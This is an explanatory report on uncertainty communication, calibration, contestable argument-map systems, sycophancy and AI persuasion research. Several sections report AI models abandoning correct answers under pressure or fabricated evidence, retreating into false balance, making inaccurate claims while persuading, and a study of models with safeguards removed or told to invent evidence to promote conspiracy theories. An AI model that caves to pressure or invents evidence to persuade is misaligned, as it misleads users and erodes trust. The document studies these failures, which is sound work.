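Experts often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. Some people saw only a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

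Across the online experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range barely changed trust in the people who produced the figure (0.03), while the sentence lowered it by 0.21. On the BBC website, readers who saw an unemployment rate of "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty, but their trust did not fall significantly. The hedges "estimated" and "around" did not lower trust in the online experiments either, apparently because people didn't take them as signs of uncertainty.

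A careful communicator should want readers to trust a figure somewhat less when it might be wrong. It is more worrying if readers lose trust in an honest source, but giving a range mostly avoids this.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics among 10,519 people in 12 countries. The effect also seems to hold on divisive topics. When van der Bles and colleagues used figures on migration to the UK, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

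But readers may learn little from the width of a range. In one of the experiments, halving or doubling the width did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the figure was. They probably couldn't tell whether 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 was a wide range for unemployment. An AI system should explain what the width means, for example by adding that the range is too wide to show whether unemployment rose or fell.

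These experiments also tested only uncertainty about a number, which Kerr and colleagues call direct uncertainty. Contested conclusions often involve indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind the number. The National Academies' risk ratio for moderate drinking had a narrow interval, but that interval doesn't account for the possible effects of other differences between drinkers and abstainers, so a reader who saw only the interval would be too confident.

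### Confidence labels and sources in chatbots

Chatbot designers can also show confidence as a label or percentage beside the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied these "factuality indicators" in *When Should I Trust This?*, using eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 American AI users and an experiment with 5,151 participants.

In the survey, 79% of respondents said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources it gave.

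Each person in the experiment saw a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer, which was either right or wrong. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble showing high or low confidence, source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing extra. People rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot, then rated their trust again after learning whether the answer was correct.

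The confidence indicators had small effects on first impressions. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on average and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. The same people gave right answers an average of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The labels therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did, even though the researchers had assigned them regardless of whether the answer was right. This shows that people respond a little to stated confidence, but the experiment can't establish whether accurate indicators would leave them better calibrated.

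Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on their trust, while correctness had a very large one. This is unsurprising, since someone who knows the answer no longer needs a clue to it. But on a contested question, readers don't get to learn the answer, so their first impression may last.

Trust fell furthest when a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong, perhaps partly because trust had started higher. Warren and colleagues suggest that designers may want to err on the side of low confidence. But the Brier score penalizes a system as much for stating 70% when it is right 90% of the time as for stating 90% when it is right 70% of the time, and readers of the underconfident system will ignore good answers. If a mistake would be dangerous, the system can say so separately from its confidence. A doctor can tell a patient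 that a lump has only a 5% chance of being cancer and still recommend a test.

A more basic problem is that interviewees disagreed about what "confidence" means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

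These readings can differ a lot. If an answer makes five independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. "90% confident" could describe each claim, but it would badly mislead anyone who applied it to the whole answer. A system can avoid this by attaching the number to a particular claim, as in "there is about a 90% chance that two drinks a day shortens life on average" (the figure is only for illustration).

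Lowering people's trust in AI also doesn't necessarily improve their judgement. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer law school admission questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with GPT-4o's advice. Highlighting uncertain words, adding a disclaimer and withholding the direct answer could all reduce overreliance, but they generally made people follow good advice less often too. In some conditions, people gained more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after deciding correctly. Cohen and colleagues' probability displays likewise didn't clearly improve accuracy.

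### Calibration without an agreed answer

Computing a Brier score requires knowing which answers were right. On contested questions, people disagree about that, so researchers have to look for substitutes.

One way to check whether a system's stated confidence is calibrated is to test it on disputes that have since been resolved. Doctors widely blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid until researchers showed that a bacterium causes many of them. A tester could give a system only the evidence available before that discovery and ask for the probability of a bacterial cause. But if the model was trained on recent text, its training data already includes the answer. Testers could avoid this by asking it to predict the results of studies that haven't reported yet, although a study's result can itself be wrong.

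Calibration on contested questions is hard to test because resolved disputes are scarce and may be easier than open ones. Suppose a tester finds 50 resolved disputes on which the system states 70% confidence. A perfectly calibrated system could easily get anywhere from 29 to 41 of them right by chance. The test would reveal gross overconfidence, but it could not distinguish a system that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 60%.

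Testers can also compare the system's confidence with the spread of expert opinion, which is useful when the evidence is too technical for anyone else to judge. But the share of experts who agree with a claim is not the probability that it is true. If 100 economists each think a claim is 70% likely, all 100 may answer "agree" in a poll, even though by their own estimates it has a 30% chance of being false. Experts can also share a mistake. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and they suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion. A poll of independent probabilities would be a better benchmark than a count of votes, but a system that had correctly spotted the guideline panel's double count would still score worse against it.

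A range of probabilities can show that a system's estimate depends on an assumption. In the guideline example, the system's chance of being right was 28% or 20%, depending on whether it shared some of the experts' mistakes. If this is unknown, the system can give both figures and explain the difference. Ranges are harder to score, however, because a very wide one, such as 5% to 95%, is rarely wrong even though it doesn't help readers.

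The system can also state what evidence would change its verdict. Before anyone looks at the two trial entries, it might say, "There is about a 28% chance that the guideline is wrong. If the registration numbers match, I would raise that to 89%." This gives readers something to check and makes the system's confidence easier to test, even without an answer key, because its current estimate must equal the average of its possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is.

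To see how this works, suppose the numbers would match 80% of the time if the system is right and 4% of the time if it is wrong. The overall chance of a match is then about 25%. After a match the probability is 89%, and without one it falls to about 7%, so the average is

0.25 × 89% + 0.75 × 7% ≈ 28%.

If a system would become more confident whatever the entries showed, it fails this test, and readers know that its stated confidence is unsound. Passing is weaker evidence that the confidence is sound, because a system can be consistent and still start from a bad estimate. A system could also name evidence that nobody will ever collect, such as a trial that assigns people to drink or abstain for 30 years. A result that could arrive soon, or a fact the reader can look up, is more useful.

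For most contested answers, combining these substitutes is probably the most defensible approach. The system can state a rounded probability, explain which assumption matters most, and name the evidence that would change the probability. Its developers can publish its record on resolved disputes and on predictions of new studies' results, with the number of cases, so that readers know whether the record covers 50 cases or 5,000.

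### Why a value disagreement should not get a probability

None of these substitutes works for a dispute about values, as the minimum wage example shows. In that example, a person favours the rise if *w* × *J* is less than 100, where *J* is the number of jobs lost and *w* is how heavily that person counts lost pay. Suppose the evidence gives a 60% chance that *J* is 20 and a 40% chance that it is 50.

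| Weight on lost pay (*w*) | If 20 jobs are lost | If 50 jobs are lost | Chance that the rise passes this person's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Favours the rise | Favours the rise | 100% |
| 3 | Favours the rise | Opposes it | 60% |
| 6 | Opposes it | Opposes it | 0% |

A system asked for "the probability that the rise is a good idea" could average the three and answer 53%. That number would be wrong for all three people and would look like uncertainty that more research could resolve. The 60% and 40% are proper probabilities because someone could later count the jobs, but no count would show what *w* ought to be.

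Saying that abortion is "60% likely to be wrong" is also ambiguous. One reader might take the figure as the share of the public that holds this view, another as the strength of the system's own leaning, and a third as the chance that a moral claim is true. Some philosophers assign probabilities to moral claims, and Anthropic similarly asks Claude to aim for calibrated uncertainty about ethics. This can be a sensible way to think through a hard choice. But there is no set of past moral questions with agreed answers for checking whether "60%" was right six times in ten, so the number would seem more authoritative than it is because it resembles forecasts that people can score.

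A system can still use probabilities for the factual parts of the dispute, and it can report poll results as evidence of what people think. If someone asks for its moral view and it chooses to give one, it can say "I lean towards" without implying that it has a track record on such questions.

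## Explanations that readers can contest

A system that says what evidence would change its conclusion should be ready to consider that evidence when a reader offers it. Suppose a system disputes a medical guideline on the grounds that the guideline panel counted one large trial twice. A doctor replies that the panel's published list repeats the trial by mistake, but that its calculation used the trial only once. Her claim is easy to check by recalculating the estimate with the trial counted once and then twice, and seeing which result matches the panel's. If she is right, the system's objection to the guideline fails.

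Contestability is a reader's ability to challenge a premise, source or inference and have the system reconsider its conclusion in response.

### What contesting requires

Chatbots already let people respond in several ways that fall short of this. Someone who asks a follow-up question, such as how large the trial was, gets more information but doesn't challenge the verdict. Someone who clicks a thumbs-down button lets the developer know they were unhappy, perhaps only with the tone, and any resulting change will come in a later model. An appeal passes the decision to a human, who may start afresh and never consider the doctor's point, though an appeal may still be what someone refused a loan needs most. None of these makes the system check whether the panel's calculation used one entry or two.

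The doctor can contest the answer only if it states its premises. If the system had written only that the benefit is "probably overstated", she would have had nothing to correct. She also needs a way to direct her objection at one premise or step, so that the system doesn't treat it as general displeasure. Finally, the conclusion has to depend on the objection's merit, changing if the sum shows one entry and staying the same if it shows two. This condition is the hardest to meet, because a system can fail it by ignoring good objections or by accepting bad ones.

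An ordinary chat window does not reliably meet these conditions. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) point out that users can object by typing a reply, but that language models are too random to guarantee the objection will have the intended effect. They propose using a formula instead of the language model for the last step, which derives the verdict from the arguments.

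### How quantitative argumentation reaches a verdict

The formula works on a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, which is an argument map with numbers. It is "bipolar" because arguments can either support or attack each other ("attack" is the field's word for an objection). Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before any support or attacks are counted. A rule then calculates each argument's final strength, starting with the arguments that have nothing beneath them and working up to the claim.

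Freedman and colleagues use a rule called DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines the strengths of an argument's supporters:

combined strength = 1 − (1 − *v*₁) × (1 − *v*₂) × … × (1 − *v*ₙ).

It combines the attackers in the same way, and a side with no arguments gets 0. If *b* is the argument's base score, *s* the combined support and *a* the combined attack, its final strength is

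- *b* + (1 − *b*) × (*s* − *a*) if support is stronger,
- *b* − *b* × (*a* − *s*) if attack is stronger,
- *b* if they are equal.

Stronger support moves the argument's score part of the way from its base value towards 1, and stronger attack moves it part of the way towards 0.

Take the claim that the guideline is right to recommend its treatment, with a base score of 0.5. One supporter is that trials show a large benefit (0.7), and another is that patients report feeling better (0.4). The attacker is that the treatment has serious side effects (0.6). The combined support is 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82, so the claim's strength is

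0.5 + 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.6) = 0.61.

Freedman's system accepts any claim above 0.5, so it would side with the guideline. Now a reader discovers that the panel really did count a trial twice, and lowers the first supporter to 0.2. The combined support drops to 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52, which is less than the attack, and the claim falls to

0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.52) = 0.46.

The verdict has changed and the reader can trace why, but the new score of 0.2 is harder to defend. Counting the trial once halves the estimated benefit, so another reader might halve the score to 0.35, or keep the original score and add the double counting as an attacker of the first supporter. The registration numbers match, so that attacker could reasonably get a score of 1.

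| What the reader does about the double count | Strength of the first supporter | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Lowers the supporter's score to 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Halves the supporter's score | 0.35 | 0.505 |
| Adds an attacker with a score of 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

These readers could all agree on the facts and still reach different verdicts. The added attacker cancels all of the trials' support, as though they had found no benefit, because a single score represents both how likely an argument is to be true and how much it matters if it is. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which each link has a separate weight for the argument's relevance. If the reader gave the link from the double count a weight of 0.5, the supporter would fall only to 0.35 and the claim would narrowly survive. Separate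 weights describe the dispute better, but they also give readers another number to disagree about.

The rule also treats arguments as independent. If a system listed the duplicated trial as two supporting arguments at 0.6 each, the rule would combine them into 0.84, repeating the panel's mistake.

Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side, or adding such an argument, never lowers the claim's score. Doing the same for an argument on the other side never raises it. An attacker of an attacker counts as being on the claim's side. They also write that an edit "will have a measurable effect on the output", but their proof doesn't show this. If one supporter has a strength of 1, the combined support is 1 whatever the other supporters score, so a reader who refutes all the others will see no change. Freedman and colleagues note that a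 different rule, quadratic energy, satisfies stricter versions of these properties.

### From single claims to open conversation

In Freedman's system, a language model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, and can do the same for each of those arguments. The same model then scores them. The researchers tested this on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, and found it about as accurate as having the models reason in ordinary prose. On medical claims, for example, GPT-4o was right 83% of the time with the best version of the method and 85% with prose reasoning.

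The researchers also give an example of a successful contest. The model Mixtral had wrongly rejected a claim because of an argument against it that had a score of 0.9. That argument contained a fallacy, and lowering its score to 0.5 produced the right verdict. However, the researchers already knew the right verdict, and a reader who wanted a wrong one could just as easily have lowered the score of a good argument.

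*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a website. A user types a claim, such as that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030, and sees a map of arguments with up to two layers, in which each argument can have up to four others supporting it and four attacking it. The user can change an argument's score with a slider, add arguments, or upload documents for the system to use. The website handles only questions with two possible answers, so a user who wants to know how alcohol affects health has to split the question into claims such as "Two drinks a day shortens life".

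Corrections in ArgLLM-App affect only the claim under discussion. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (March 2026), Dejl, Williams and Toni presented ArgEval, in which corrections carry over to later cases. They used it to recommend treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. ArgEval reads clinical guidelines and builds a general map of the arguments about each treatment, with conditions for when each argument applies. For a particular patient, it removes the arguments whose conditions the patient doesn't meet. Changing an argument in the general map therefore affects every later patient to whom it applies.

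The researchers tested ArgEval on 360 invented patients, comparing its recommendations on nine treatments with labels based on rules that an oncologist had reviewed. They then corrected a version with middling results, using a single patient for whom it had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. One correction adjusted the scores of the arguments about high-dose radiotherapy. The other clarified two descriptions so that the system would detect when the tumour's location rules out surgery. Across all the patients, the share of recommendations matching the labels rose from 80% to 88%, or by about 250 out of 3,240.

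The two corrections produced a large gain, but the same language model scored almost as well (87.75%, compared with 87.84%) when the researchers simply asked it how strongly it recommended each treatment. The difference was about three recommendations, although the corrected version also ranked the treatments better. The researchers could also see the right answers when they chose what to correct. A mistaken correction would carry over to later patients as easily as a correct one, so a system that learns from readers in this way needs someone to check each change before it is applied to other patients.

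*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, November 2026) presents a chat system for open conversation that draws an argument map beside its answers, using one of four kinds of map. Several language models vote on each map, and the model that drew it has to repair it if it doesn't win a majority. On quantitative maps and on Bayesian ones, which use probabilities, readers can change a number or add or remove an argument, and the map recalculates at once. When they submit their edits, the system instructs the model either to adopt them or to justify keeping its original map. This instruction is the part of Glassbox that comes closest to meeting the condition about merit, because the model has to assess the objection before accepting it.

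In the published demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth request that month to review a paper. The claim for accepting starts at 40% in the map. The researcher changes the score for having enough spare capacity from 0.60 to 0.90, which raises the claim to 52%, and adds a note. The model adopts the edit and drops an objection about other commitments, so the claim ends at 63%. Deferring to the researcher is reasonable here because people know their own workload better than a chatbot does. But a reader who changes a score in a map about the MMR vaccine usually has no such private knowledge, and the paper does not report how often the model rejects bad edits.

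Nowak and colleagues tested whether drawing a map makes answers less accurate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without a map and with each of the two kinds of map that readers can edit. The tests were HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage), expert-level exam questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts).

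| Model and test | No map | Quantitative map | Bayesian map |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, HellaSwag | 90.0 | 91.4 | 86.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, exam questions | 20.2 | 19.7 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, StrategyQA | 84.6 | 79.5 | 85.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, HellaSwag | 85.8 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, exam questions | 25.6 | 26.6 | 28.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, StrategyQA | 84.6 | 82.8 | 84.3 |

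They conclude that maps cause no systematic loss of accuracy. That seems fair for Claude, but DeepSeek lost between three and five points in three of its six comparisons, and a developer would want to know why before using maps with it. Nobody contested anything in these tests, so the figures measure only the accuracy of the initial answers, which could get better or worse once readers contest them.

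### Whether the graphs are faithful by construction

Dejl and colleagues describe explanations drawn from such graphs as "faithful by construction". They are right in one respect, because the formula computes the verdict only from the displayed arguments and scores. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the 0.61. In the experiments with planted hints, by contrast, a professor's supposed opinion could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

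A hint can still influence the graph at an earlier stage, because the language model writes the arguments and chooses their scores. If a user mentions that they enjoy wine, the model might score "moderate drinking protects the heart" at 0.8 instead of 0.5. The formula would then compute a verdict from the inflated score. The reader would see the 0.8 but have no way to find out where it came from.

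The claim's own base score is the least explained part of the graph. Freedman and colleagues tested both fixing it at 0.5, so that the verdict depended only on the arguments, and letting the model choose it. On medical claims, GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with the fixed score and 83% with its own. Most of the other models tested also did better when choosing the score themselves. The extra accuracy comes from the model's overall opinion of the claim, which enters the graph as a single number with no reason given.

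The paper's opening illustration has the same feature. It gives the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain a final strength of 0.75, with a supporting argument at 0.85 and an attacking argument at 0.70. Under DF-QuAD, those two arguments would raise a claim from 0.5 only to 0.575. If the illustration follows that rule, the claim must have started at about 0.71, and the displayed arguments added only about 0.04.

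Nowak and colleagues make a more modest claim about Glassbox, that a map shows "the model's stated reasoning, not its internal computation", and they plan to test how faithful the maps are.

The graph therefore faithfully represents only the steps after the scores are assigned. This is still useful, because a reader can dispute an inflated score of 0.8 without knowing what inflated it. But if the model never wrote the argument that most of the heart benefit disappears in better studies, the graph will look complete without it, and only a reader who already knows that argument can add it.

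### Whether readers contest well

The papers on Freedman's system, ArgEval and Glassbox leave user studies to future work. Their results come from corrections the researchers made themselves or from tests without any corrections. The experiments on argument maps give some idea of how users might do. Maps helped people notice bad inferences in logic questions but didn't make false statements about pictures easier to catch. That second result matters here because a reader who can't tell that a premise is false won't know which slider to move.

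Letting readers change the verdict also creates a new way to lose accuracy. Suppose a system is right about 80 of 100 claims. If readers overturn half of the 20 wrong verdicts, they gain ten, but if they also overturn one in eight of the right ones, they lose ten. In general, if the system is right with frequency *p*, contesting raises accuracy only when

(1 − *p*) × share of wrong verdicts overturned > *p* × share of right verdicts overturned.

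At *p* = 0.8, readers have to overturn wrong verdicts more than four times as often as right ones, and at *p* = 0.95 more than 19 times as often. They may well not manage this on contested questions, because people tend to look hardest for faults in conclusions they dislike. For example, the person most eager to lower a score on a map about vaccines and autism probably already believes the two are linked.

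A useful trial would give ordinary readers maps on subjects they care about, plant a fault in some of the maps, and compare the accuracy of the verdicts before and after the readers' edits. One group should only be able to type objections into a chat window, since that is all most people can do now. The trial should also compare a system that applies every edit with one that assesses edits first. If the system can reject bad objections, readers don't need to be right nineteen times as often as they are wrong, because most bad objections will do no harm beyond the time it takes to answer them.

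### Objections and pressure

Yin and colleagues define the "contestability problem" as how to change the weights in a graph so that a chosen argument reaches the strength the user wants. This makes sense for a film recommender, one of their examples, because a good recommendation is one that suits the user's taste. On a factual question, the same procedure would give every reader the conclusion they already believed.

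Language models already tend toward sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a report on how AI models handle climate science. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers disputed correct answers from 15 models, at first simply disagreeing and later posing as experts and citing made-up evidence. All of the models eventually gave in, and some ended up denying that climate change is mainly due to carbon dioxide. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed with correct answers.

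About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. If 40 of 100 correct answers had changed, for example, about 32 would have changed at the first challenge, and 60 would have stayed the same through every challenge. The eight-in-ten figure is still the most worrying one in the coverage, because the first challenge gave the models no argument for changing their answers.

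*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) similarly found that models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average after the user stated a bare opinion. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges lead models to change right answers to wrong ones but not to correct wrong ones, so asking a chatbot whether it is sure is a poor way to check its answer.

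Fabricated reasons can do more damage than bare opinions. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of suggesting a wrong answer. The most disruptive reduced the models' performance by 34%, compared with 11% and 7% for the others. Some of the models that reasoned best without interference, including DeepSeek V3.2, were highly vulnerable to misleading justifications written by a model. A system would be easy to fool if it changed its verdict whenever an objection looked like an argument, so it has to check whether the argument is sound.

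A model can also give in to a user without reversing its verdict. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. The sycophantic reply mentions "various theories" and calls the science "complex and still debated", while the better reply says scientists overwhelmingly reject the link. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes false balance as the natural form of sycophantic retreat when experts agree. A test that detects only reversed verdicts would miss this, and the user might mistake the vagueness for open-mindedness.

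### How to respond to reasons

Disagreement without a stated reason is usually only weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, they will object to 6 wrong ones and 27 right ones. An objection therefore lowers the chance that the answer is right from 90% to about 82%, which is enough reason to recheck the answer but not to reverse it. If the same user repeats the objection, the probability should barely change, because someone who objects once will usually object again.

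An objection deserves more weight when it contains something the system can check. The doctor's point about the panel's calculation does, so the system should redo the sum before replying. If the result supports her, it might write:

> You're right. The panel's figure matches the calculation that includes the trial once, so the trial was listed twice but counted only once. I withdraw my claim that the guideline overstates the benefit.

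In its reply, the system states which premise failed and what follows from it, so the doctor can see that it didn't simply give in. If she had only repeated that the panel would never make such a mistake, the system should have kept its verdict, explained that the sum still requires two entries, and asked whether she had a copy of the calculation that showed otherwise. That would avoid stubbornness by telling her what evidence could change the verdict.

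Developers could also have a second copy of the model judge an objection outside the conversation in which it arose. They would give this copy the premise, the objection and the evidence, but not say which side the user is on or how often the user has complained, so neither could sway its judgement. Training can help too. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) reports that targeted training, added after a model's main training, helped it resist pressure on scientific questions.

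Training against sycophancy could go too far and make a model reject good objections too. To detect this, researchers have to measure both harmful and helpful changes of answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, in which a model switches from a right answer to a wrong one after a rebuttal, from progressive sycophancy, in which it switches from a wrong answer to a right one. The rebuttals include fabricated support in both cases. A model that switches to the right answer because of an invented citation would also switch to a wrong answer for the same reason.

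A test of contestability would therefore need both sound and unsound objections. Suppose one model revises its answer after 90% of sound objections and 80% of unsound ones, and another does so after 70% and 10%. The first accepts more corrections, but the second is much better at distinguishing sound objections from unsound ones. The second would serve readers better on a contested question, where many objections come from people who simply dislike the answer.

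### Legal rights to an explanation

European law gives people some rights to have decisions explained and to challenge them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

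In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a related right in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A graph of weighted arguments might not be enough either, if the person couldn't tell how her data had affected the scores.

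Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, in fields such as employment, education and credit. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must, if asked, give them a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not itself give them a right to have the decision changed.

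The Act generally began to apply on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amendment that year postponed the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the postponed rules are those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on its face it has applied since August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed sections contain the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so people may not be able to rely on it in practice until December 2027.

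All three rights concern decisions about a particular person. The woman who was refused a phone contract can demand an explanation, but someone who asks a chatbot whether moderate drinking shortens life cannot use these rights to challenge the answer. Whether that reader can contest it depends on how the developer built the system.

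## Informing and persuading, with one advocate or two

A reader who cannot contest an answer depends on the system not to slant it, and a system can slant an answer without lying. Suppose a treatment showed a benefit in four trials and no benefit in six. If the system accurately describes the four and leaves out the six, everything it says is true, but the reader will probably conclude that the treatment works.

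### Where informing ends

An adviser informs people by giving them a fair sample of the evidence, whichever conclusion it supports, and persuades them by choosing a conclusion first and then looking for whatever will get them to accept it. Persuasion becomes manipulation when it works only because people don't see how the adviser is doing it, for example when the adviser hides or invents evidence or plays on an irrelevant fear.

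An adviser can be informing or persuading people regardless of how much their beliefs change. An AI system's explanation of why the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism may change many minds and still only inform people, provided the system would have given the opposite answer if the studies had come out the other way. Persuasion can also be honest. A defence lawyer argues for a conclusion chosen in advance, but everyone in court knows this, and a prosecutor argues the other side.

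The system that describes four trials out of ten is not informing, because its sample is unfair. Whether it is manipulating depends on what the reader knows. Say a trial has a two-in-three chance of finding a benefit if the treatment works and a one-in-three chance if it doesn't. Each favourable trial then doubles the odds that the treatment works, and each unfavourable one halves them. From even odds, a reader who takes the four trials for a fair sample reaches

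2⁴ = 16 to 1, or 94%,

while a reader who sees all ten reaches

2⁴ ÷ 2⁶ = 1 to 4, or 20%.

Suppose a third reader sees only the four trials, but knows that there were ten and that the system picked out all the favourable ones. She can work out that the other six found nothing, so she also arrives at 20%. She isn't misled by the same true sentences that badly mislead another reader. A label such as "this is one side of the case" is only part of the remedy, because without the total she can't tell whether the four favourable trials came from a set of five or forty.

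People who ask a general-purpose assistant whether a treatment works expect a fair account, so giving them the four trials without comment is manipulation by this definition. The same text would be honest advocacy if the user had asked for the best case in favour. The definitions fit less well when nobody intended the slant, as when a badly worded search finds only the favourable trials. The reader still ends up at 94%, although nobody has manipulated them.

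### What makes AI arguments persuasive

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. Many researchers had thought that evidence had little effect on people who believe conspiracy theories. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a follow-up in which the conversations reduced belief whether or not people recognised the AI as an AI.

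To find out what makes such conversations persuasive, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They told the models to use strategies such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, and giving facts and evidence. Facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

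When models made more checkable claims, they were more persuasive, but their claims tended to be less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. Telling it to use information therefore raised the number of inaccurate claims per conversation from about two to nine or ten, and roughly doubled the number of accurate ones.

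The false claims seem to have been a side effect of making so many claims, not the reason the models were persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Developers may therefore be able to keep persuasive answers true without making them much less persuasive.

A year later, many of the same researchers compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The study included 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included former world debating champions and professional fundraisers, and most could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on British policy questions compared with an unrelated chat, and how much further AI moved them.

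| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly that length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The most likely explanation is that the limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, although people also had more time to think between the slower messages.

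Across groups and versions of AI, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of their partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether they felt the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Readers seem to treat quantity partly as a substitute for quality, much as people did with longer explanations in Steyvers' experiments.

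When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI had also raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as the canvassers, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation had little lasting effect on people's political views, but many people now talk to chatbots every day.

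### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If people can't tell true claims from false ones, AI might talk them into conspiracy theories as easily as out of them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to a separate check.

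The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models with their normal safeguards, but with explicit permission to invent evidence.

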